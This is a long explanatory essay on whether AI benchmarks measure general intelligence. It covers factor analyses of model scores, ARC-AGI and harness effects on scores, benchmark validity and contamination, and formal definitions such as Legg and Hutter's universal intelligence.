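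Developers also know which benchmarks customers and rivals will look at. A laboratory that prepares its models thoroughly for one well-known test probably prepares them for others too, so scores would partly reflect how hard each laboratory tried. Correlations caused by this preparation should weaken on unfamiliar tests. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, three tests from human psychology still correlated strongly with standard benchmarks. This suggests that preparation isn't the main reason for the correlations, but the study tested only ten models.

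Model size is the most obvious candidate for the common cause, but size itself depends on budget. Developers with more money can pay for more parameters, more data and more engineers, all of which raise scores on all kinds of benchmarks. A budget is therefore a common cause of the kind Spearman's theory requires, but it isn't an ability of the model.

### Taking size out of the scores

Kearns tried to separate what models can do from how big they are, using 4,395 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and naming the shape that drawing code would produce.

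The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its parameter count and correlated the residuals, which lowered the average to 0.48. Model size therefore accounts for some of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlations are about as strong as those between human tests. They could still reflect the amount and quality of training data.

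In his main analysis, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size influences five hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the 19 scores. Each capability also varies for reasons other than size. As in ordinary factor analysis, each task has its own error term, so that a confusingly worded task doesn't distort the capability estimates.

Kearns also converted the scores to a different scale. On a task with two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so 50% becomes the bottom of the scale. The conversion also stretches the top, so going from 90% to 95% on such a task counts twice as much as going from 70% to 75%.

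One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared in an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, while the largest factor in the structured capabilities model accounted for 41%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained the same way. But he also fitted a version that used converted scores and no information about size.

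| Version of Kearns's analysis | Scores converted | Size included | Largest factors' shares of common variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Converted scores only | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor split up when Kearns converted the scores, and adding size to the analysis changed almost nothing. This suggests that the apparent dominance of one factor depends on the scale used for the scores, much as apparent speed-ups in AI progress do. It is poor evidence that the factor simply reflected size.

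The split also doesn't rule out a general factor. Kearns allowed his factors to correlate with one another so, like the three factors Burnell and colleagues found, they may share a more general one. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor, so calling that factor a proxy for size leaves most of it unexplained.

The three main capabilities look sensible, but Kearns did not name any capabilities in advance, and people can find a sensible story for many groupings. The first capability improves even in fairly small models and matters most for counting and simple lookups. The second matters for sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and helps them track objects through a series of swaps.

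Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each task, he fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is further evidence that the scores share something besides size. The scores don't show what that is, and Kearns says that his data don't support causal conclusions.

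### Many models and one model

Even a perfect factor analysis would describe how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works.

Left and right leg lengths correlate almost perfectly across people, so a factor analysis would report one dimension of leg length. But the legs are separate, and a person can break one without breaking the other. Similarly, mathematics and history scores could rise together in every new model because developers improve both, even if each model used entirely separate mechanisms for the two subjects.

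A general factor can also fail to reveal an ability that all the models share. Correlations depend on how far each model is from the average, so they don't reflect anything that is identical in every model. If every model in a study used the same reasoning procedure, and scores differed only because some models had learned more facts, the general factor would not reflect that procedure, even if every answer depended on it. Krakauer suggests that correlations between benchmarks may reflect a mechanism shared by all models, such as their common architecture. A shared architecture may well explain why models are good at many things, but it can explain the correlations only if some models have a better version of it than others.

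Psychology has long separated the study of mechanisms that people share from the study of differences between people. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces this division to a 1957 lecture by Lee Cronbach. Benchmark correlations describe differences between models, whereas the claim that a model has one underlying ability is about mechanisms.

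### Experiments that could tell the difference

To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to change something in a model and see which abilities change with it. This is much easier with AI than with people, because researchers can copy a model exactly, alter the copy, and undo the damage afterwards.

One experiment would train a copy of a model on a single domain, such as geometry, and test it on unrelated ones, such as contract law. A second copy would get the same amount of training on something else, since any extra training might help. If the geometry training strengthens a common cause, scores should rise nearly everywhere. On Thomson's theory, the gains should shrink as tasks share fewer processes with geometry. Under mutualism, the copy trained on geometry might do no better at law at first but then learn it faster. A lack of transfer alone wouldn't refute the common-cause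 theory, since the training might have taught only tricks specific to geometry.

The explanations' predictions differ more sharply when parts of a model are disabled. In Thomson's example of 1,000 processes, switching off all 500 that one test uses would make the model fail that test completely and lose about half of the processes that each other test uses. If there is one common cause, disabling it should harm every ability, while disabling anything else should harm only the abilities that specifically need it. If mutualism is right, disabling mathematics in a trained model may harm little else, because mathematics helped the other abilities develop during training but is no longer needed for them. Leaving mathematics out of the training data, however, should make the model worse at other subjects too.

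Researchers already have some of the tools. Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al. both intervened inside Leela's chess network, though they examined one skill in a narrow system. Kearns suggests using similar methods on the circuits behind language models' capabilities. An experiment on general ability would have to measure how an intervention affects dozens of unrelated tasks.

An experiment that looks for a general ability by disabling parts of a model needs to rule out trivial results. Disconnecting a car's battery stops the engine from starting and turns off the lights and the radio, but the battery isn't the car's general ability. A language model has to read every question and write every answer, so damage to either function will ruin its scores on all benchmarks. A component would be more convincing evidence of a general ability if removing it left the model able to copy text and answer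 easy questions, but made it worse at hard problems in mathematics, history and programming alike.

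## Do high benchmark scores show intelligence or trained skill?

A student who has seen the exam beforehand can get full marks without understanding the subject. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that most tests of AI have a milder version of this problem. A developer who wants a program to play chess well can write chess knowledge into it or train it on millions of games. Both methods work, but neither helps the program learn bridge. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests Chollet designed, says that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill. For a similar reason, Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor was intelligence or achievement.

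### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If Anna and Ben are equally skilled at a new board game, but Anna has practised for 20 hours and Ben for 200, Anna seems to have learned more efficiently.

Chollet calls the hours of practice "experience". We would also need to know Anna's and Ben's priors, meaning what each of them knew before the first game. If Anna grew up playing a very similar game, her 20 hours are less impressive. The difficulty of generalisation, meaning how much the test differs from what the players have practised, matters too. If Ben's opponents always play openings he has seen many times, he can win from memory. Chollet's definition gives credit for coping with unfamiliar situations, but less credit if that took more knowledge and practice. It also covers a range of tasks, so learning one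 game quickly isn't enough. His mathematical version measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. A surgeon of 60 may learn new techniques more slowly than she did at 25 and still make much better decisions. Most people wouldn't say she had become less intelligent.

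A more practical objection is that nobody can measure the priors and experience of today's models. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. Even with a complete list of it, someone would have to decide how much counts as practice for a particular task, such as whether a page of knitting patterns helps a model with puzzles about coloured grids. The difficulty of generalisation is just as hard to measure, because it depends on how close the most similar training examples are to the task. It also isn't clear how to compare a model with a person, since a newborn baby's brain comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a model starts from random numbers. The definition explains well why a score can mislead, but it doesn't provide an intelligence score for any current language model.

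### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's tests, now called ARC-AGI, are meant to avoid this problem by using unfamiliar tasks that require only knowledge all test-takers share. In versions 1 and 2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. The tasks rely on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC Prize keeps the tasks it uses for official scores off the internet so that developers can't train on them.

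*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of version 1, and that together they solved every task. For version 2, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. ARC Prize therefore says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. A typical person may score much lower, because a task would count as solvable even if only two out of ten people solved it.

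Language models did badly on version 1 for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize (2025) calls version 1 the only benchmark that showed when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". By 2026, the best models scored about as high as the two people.

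Version 2 came out in March 2025, and scores fell back to almost zero. In the launch results that eWeek listed, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0%, DeepSeek-R1 0.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3%. By the end of the year, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30 per task.

For version 3, game designers made hundreds of small turn-based games by hand. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players must experiment to find out even what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the median among only the people who completed it, and players who need more than that lose marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although people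 could solve every game.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol, its successor, scored 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### Whose score is it?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the questions, manages its memory and tools, and sends back its answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two problems with the official harness of the time. After every move in a game, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

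OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, while writing a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect when it tested Astra on hidden games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

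| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard harness it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. One possible explanation is that the model loses its private reasoning between moves, which has no effect when it does no reasoning.

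Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, more than the 33 points between Astra and Opus 5 in the Standard harness. A score on this test therefore reflects both the model and its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the launch coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

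Which harness is better depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks a future AI with human-level generality should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI prefers to test models with the settings its customers use. OpenAI has the better case if the test is meant to show whether Astra can learn. Nobody would test how well a person learns by erasing her memory of her own thoughts after each move. Retained reasoning and compaction also add no information about the games, so the model has to discover the rules itself. The Standard score is still useful because it shows that Astra isn't nearly as good at choosing which notes to leave for itself as it is at learning.

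The answer would be different if the harness's makers had built in knowledge of the games, because that would be what Chollet calls buying skill. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the claim is accurate, the games were the same ones on which Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, and the harness contained nothing specific to them, then the gap between Opus 5 and Astra would mostly reflect a difference in memory management.

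A harness can also include tools. ARC Prize tried Astra in one that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then a combat program, then a program to predict patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Did Astra learn the games or practise for them?

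Astra's success could mean that it has acquired the ability that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure. The games were hidden, so it could hardly have memorised their rules. Its notes show it working them out, using its own compact notation to record where objects were and which actions had to happen in which order. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's representative Greg Kamradt praised Astra for "how efficiently it learns".

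The alternative is that the test failed to separate learning from earlier practice. It counts actions only from the start of each game, so the count leaves out any training a developer gave the model beforehand on the public games and similar ones. Astra might then need few actions on a new game because it had already played a million others. This is Chollet's original complaint, applied to his own test. Many of the human testers must have played video games before too, but far fewer than a million.

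Models started near zero on each of the three versions and improved a great deal within a year or so of the first breakthrough. That could be because they were becoming better learners or because developers were getting used to the format.

The hidden games are good evidence that Astra can learn a new game of this kind in few moves, but poor evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person over its whole history, because that comparison requires a full record of its training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

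A good way to distinguish the explanations would be to give Astra a kind of test whose format no developer had seen. If practice explains its success, its score should fall sharply. The new test would have to be no harder for people than the old one, since otherwise a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Chollet said what he wanted to measure and designed a test around it, but not all benchmarks are designed this way. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles and found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. The designers of 27% of the benchmarks chose at least some questions because they were easy to get. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, so most give readers no direct evidence that a high score would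 carry over to anything outside the test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and set aside eight that had technical problems or no longer separated the models. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

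For most of the capability concepts, they didn't. Desai and colleagues also tested whether one ability score was enough to predict a model's individual answers on two benchmarks, or whether each benchmark needed its own score. They measured accuracy as the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate scores raised that chance by 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks have slightly less in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

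Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format (multiple choice, written answers matched to a key, or written answers marked by another language model) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. Existing benchmarks don't combine formats and concepts evenly, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

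Some benchmarks may not measure what they are said to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is given only the fact that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A company could therefore report that its model had become less biased when it had only become better at reasoning.

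These results are strong evidence that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, but weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in models. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for differences in general ability. Reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar ability.

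### When two tests of validity disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general test-taking. The data came from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

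In a structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept a single factor both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

A predictive test checks whether describing a model in more detail predicts its performance better than one general score does. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. The 3.7-point improvement is small, but its 95% interval (1.9 to 5.5 points) excludes zero.

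These results are compatible because, in a sample of 96, a small but real pattern can easily fail parallel analysis and still improve a forecast slightly. The three factors also forecast the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so whatever the average missed wasn't specific to paid work.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses before the analysis and reported two of the four as failures, which makes the results more believable. But Zhu didn't specify the prediction method in advance, and the improvement disappears with methods based on decision trees, though those fitted the data worse. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been a better test. For now, a model's average score already gives a buyer most of the information the economic benchmarks could add.

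### Leaked and faulty questions

Contamination happens when a test's questions get into a model's training data. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old questions makes contamination more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks.

The questions and answers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, have been on the internet since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same type and difficulty and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones and that this contamination had inflated their scores. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so they could solve problems of this type that they had not seen before.

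Leaked GSM8K questions had made some models look better than they were, and the test also contained mistakes. In 2025, a group at MIT checked the questions that leading models tended to get wrong, removed 110 of the test's 1,319 questions as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answers to 10 more. On the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 3.1 405B had each made 45 errors. On the corrected version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17, a large difference that the faulty questions had hidden.

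### Giving a machine an IQ test

In April 2025 the website TrackingAI gave OpenAI's o3 an online IQ test from Mensa Norway, and o3 scored 136. On a similar test that had never been online, it scored about 116. The gap may be due to the online test's questions appearing in o3's training data, though the offline test may also have been harder.

Even if the questions were completely secret, o3's IQ wouldn't mean the same thing as a person's. Someone with an IQ of 116 did better than about 86% of people, which is informative because IQ predicts how people do at school and at work. Psychologists have no such evidence about machines, and there are good reasons to expect a different pattern. Repeating a list of digits is a reasonable test of a person's working memory, but any computer can repeat a million digits. A large vocabulary is a sign of ability in people partly because most of them hear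 roughly similar amounts of language, and quick learners remember more of it. A language model has a large vocabulary because its developer trained it on a large part of the internet.

IQ tests limit differences in priors and experience by comparing people of about the same age, who have broadly similar brains and upbringings. People and language models lack these similarities, so comparing their scores doesn't limit those differences. Haznitrama and colleagues' picture and written versions of Raven's matrices suggest that even the same puzzle can place different demands on a person and a model.

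### Is prediction enough?

One reply to all these doubts is that a score only needs to predict performance. If it predicts how well a model will do a job, an employer doesn't need to know whether the model is intelligent or well trained, just as a driving examiner doesn't need to know how a candidate learned to park.

The available evidence supports this reply, but there is little evidence for most benchmarks. Zhu's forecasts were accurate, but they used benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores. A forecast can also fail once developers train for the test, because the score then rises without the same improvement elsewhere. Some developers apparently did this with GSM8K.

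The distinction between intelligence and trained skill also affects the predictions. A firm that uses a model to prepare tax returns can safely ignore the distinction while the tax rules stay much the same. If the government rewrites the rules, the firm needs to know how quickly the model can learn the new ones, and the model's score on last year's returns may be a poor guide to that.

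## Can intelligence be defined without choosing a set of tasks?

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 out of 1 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent B scores 0.5 in both. If the maze has a weight of w and the card game has the rest, A's overall score is

0.9 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7 × w,

and B's is 0.5 whatever the weights are. A counts as more intelligent if w is above 3/7, or about 43%, and B does if it is below. Knowing more about the agents wouldn't help, because the open question is how much mazes matter. Anyone who writes an IQ test or a benchmark makes this choice, often without saying so, by deciding which questions to include.

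A definition could avoid weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This rule can rank some agents on a short list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it ranks no agent above another if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. If two agents behave differently, then at some point they choose different actions, say left and right, after the same history. One environment leads them to that point, then always rewards the agent that went left and never the one that went right. Another environment does the opposite. Each agent therefore does better than the other somewhere, even if one is brilliant and the other does nothing, so a fully general definition needs weights.

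### Every environment a computer could simulate

The best-known attempt to define intelligence without picking tasks includes all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. For example, it might toss two coins each round and reward the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's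 complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If the card game takes 10 bits to describe and the maze takes 13, the card game counts eight times as much, so the maze has a ninth of their combined weight. B then scores higher than A, 0.50 to 0.28.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simple explanations.

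*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with them that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems partly right. If we know that an agent will only drive taxis, we have no reason to give coin-guessing games more weight than traffic. But some decline in the weights is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments, and positive weights on all of them can have a finite total only if nearly all are tiny.

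The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. The crude learner ranks higher because it can exploit some pattern in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. But the crude learner fails if the only way to earn a reward is to alternate between up and down, since it doesn't take its last action into account. An agent with a slightly longer memory does better. Looking two steps ahead also raises an agent's universal intelligence, but only through the extra rewards it brings, as when the agent climbs a playground slide, which earns nothing, in order to slide down, which earns a lot.

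Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that generates an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true score but never show how close it has come. A practical test could run the agent in a random sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure, such as one that combines a program's length with its running time.

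This is a bigger problem for testing intelligence than for defining it. Legg and Hutter point out that mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

### The machine that sets the weights

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The rules of chess take one line in a language with a built-in chess command and many lines in a language without one. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer, and measure the length of programs written for it.

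Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. Because the weights are powers of 2, a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, even though 20 bits is trivial for a program millions of bits long. In the example, a machine on which the maze takes 10 bits and the card game 13 would give the maze eight-ninths of their combined weight, and A would score higher, 0.82 to 0.50.

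Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that it could be large. In their example environment, one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward. They constructed weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. An agent that makes the right first choice therefore scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, whatever either does afterwards.

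The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence on the original machine. If the new machine gives enough weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action, AIXI scores almost nothing. Leike and Hutter also proved that, on a suitable machine, an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These machines needn't be very different from the original, although Leike and Hutter call some of the machines in their proofs unnatural. Cutting the weight of all other environments by a factor of 1,000 takes only about 10 extra bits per program, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Nobody has found a neutral way to pick the most natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt based on how easily machines can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

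According to Legg and Hutter, the ranking of their simple learners wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. But choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how much each task counts, so anyone using their formula still has to choose between the maze and the card game.

### A game against slower and slower opponents

In 2011 Bill Hibbard proposed a measure that needs no weights. In each round, a predictor and an evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor has learned to predict the evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches every time.

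An evader that always plays 0 is easy to learn. A much harder one works out what the predictor is about to choose and plays the other digit, but this takes at least as much computation as the predictor uses. Hibbard therefore sorted evaders into levels by how quickly their running time grows as the game goes on. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, judge a predictor by the growth rates of the evaders it can learn, and treat the choice of a scale for growth rates as a separate decision. Hibbard's original scale compared running times with a standard list of functions, and a gain of one level on it is a poor indication of how much harder the new evaders are. Each alternative scale produces a different measure of intelligence.

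Suppose predictor P learns every evader that takes fewer than n² steps in round n, predictor Q learns every evader that takes fewer than n³, and each fails against some evaders that take slightly longer than its limit. The functions n² and n³ are far apart on a scale called the slow-growing hierarchy, so Q scores much higher on it. But on the fast-growing hierarchy, which starts with n + 1, 2n and n × 2ⁿ, both predictors pass the 2n level and fail the n × 2ⁿ level, so they tie.

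These two scales can't rank P and Q in opposite orders, because a predictor that learns every evader below n³ steps also learns every evader below n². But they give different sizes for the gap between P and Q. Without a reason to prefer one scale, we know that Q is better but not by how much.

Hibbard's measure isn't computable either. For any computer program, we can build a predictor that always plays 1 until the program stops and then switches to an excellent strategy. This predictor would score high if the program eventually stops and low if it runs forever. A general method for calculating scores could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

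The measure also ignores how long learning takes. A predictor that makes a billion mistakes before it learns to predict an evader gets the same credit as one that makes three, although efficient learning is central to Chollet's definition.

Above all, the measure tests skill at one prediction game. Alexander and Hibbard accept that an AI could be bad at this game and very intelligent in other ways, and that someone could just as well measure an AI by its Elo rating at chess. They prefer the prediction game partly because it has no ceiling. For any predictor, another predictor can learn all the same evaders and at least one more.

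### Taking the tasks from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis, and is not meant to be neutral between tasks. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points.

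| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The individual scores are more informative than the total score. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

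Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74% and GPT-4 41%. If the three memory domains had the 20% weights instead, the scores would be 44% and 24%. The weights within domains are just as debatable. Planning is worth one point, while speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, is worth ten.

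GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system that passed everything would score 100% however the points were divided, so the framework's definition of AGI hardly depends on the weights. But the weights greatly affect its measure of how close a system is to AGI, so GPT-5's score of 57% depends partly on how the points were divided.

Adding up the scores is also a choice, because it lets a high score in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. Fares Fourati's *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, from October 2025, penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 only about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. The best method depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in practice. A model with no long-term memory can still answer a medical question,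 but it can't keep track of a patient's health over several years.

Because the domains come from factor analysis, they could miss an ability that all healthy adults share equally but machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately exclude physical skills. Their framework lists abilities that people can assess by hand rather than providing an automatic test, so the 2025 scores aren't updated automatically when new models come out.

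### Is any intelligence general?

Some critics think the search for a task-independent definition is hopeless because general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997.

Suppose a sequence has three digits, each 0 or 1, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Someone who has seen that the first two digits are 0 knows that the full sequence is 000 or 001, but any rule for guessing the third digit will be right half the time, the same as flipping a coin. The no free lunch theorems show that, for certain kinds of problems, every method performs the same when averaged equally over all possible problems of that kind.

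Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their formula because it doesn't weight environments equally. The theorems don't apply to everyday life either, where the past is usually a good guide to the future. But they do show that one agent can be better than another only under a particular weighting of problems.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related argument without relying on the theorems, saying in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people are good at dealing with the physical world and with each other, and think of themselves as general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted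 that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he considers a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains come close to this.

LeCun answered by calculating that human brains can follow only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for classifying images. Suppose a person sees an image made of a million bits, about one for each fibre in an optic nerve, and has to answer yes or no. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for matching answers to images. A few quadrillion bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so human brains can follow at most about 2^(10^16) of these rules.

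The calculation is correct, but by that standard nothing could be called "general", because no machine that fits inside the universe could follow more than a tiny fraction of those rules. Nearly all the rules are also useless. They have no pattern, so they would give unrelated answers for two almost identical photographs.

Hassabis's criterion has the opposite fault. A home computer from 1980 with unlimited memory and time could also learn anything computable by trying every possible program in turn, but nobody would call it intelligent. LeCun made a similar point about people, who could compute anything given endless pens and paper but would be very inefficient at most of it. Hassabis's better argument, in the same post, was that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

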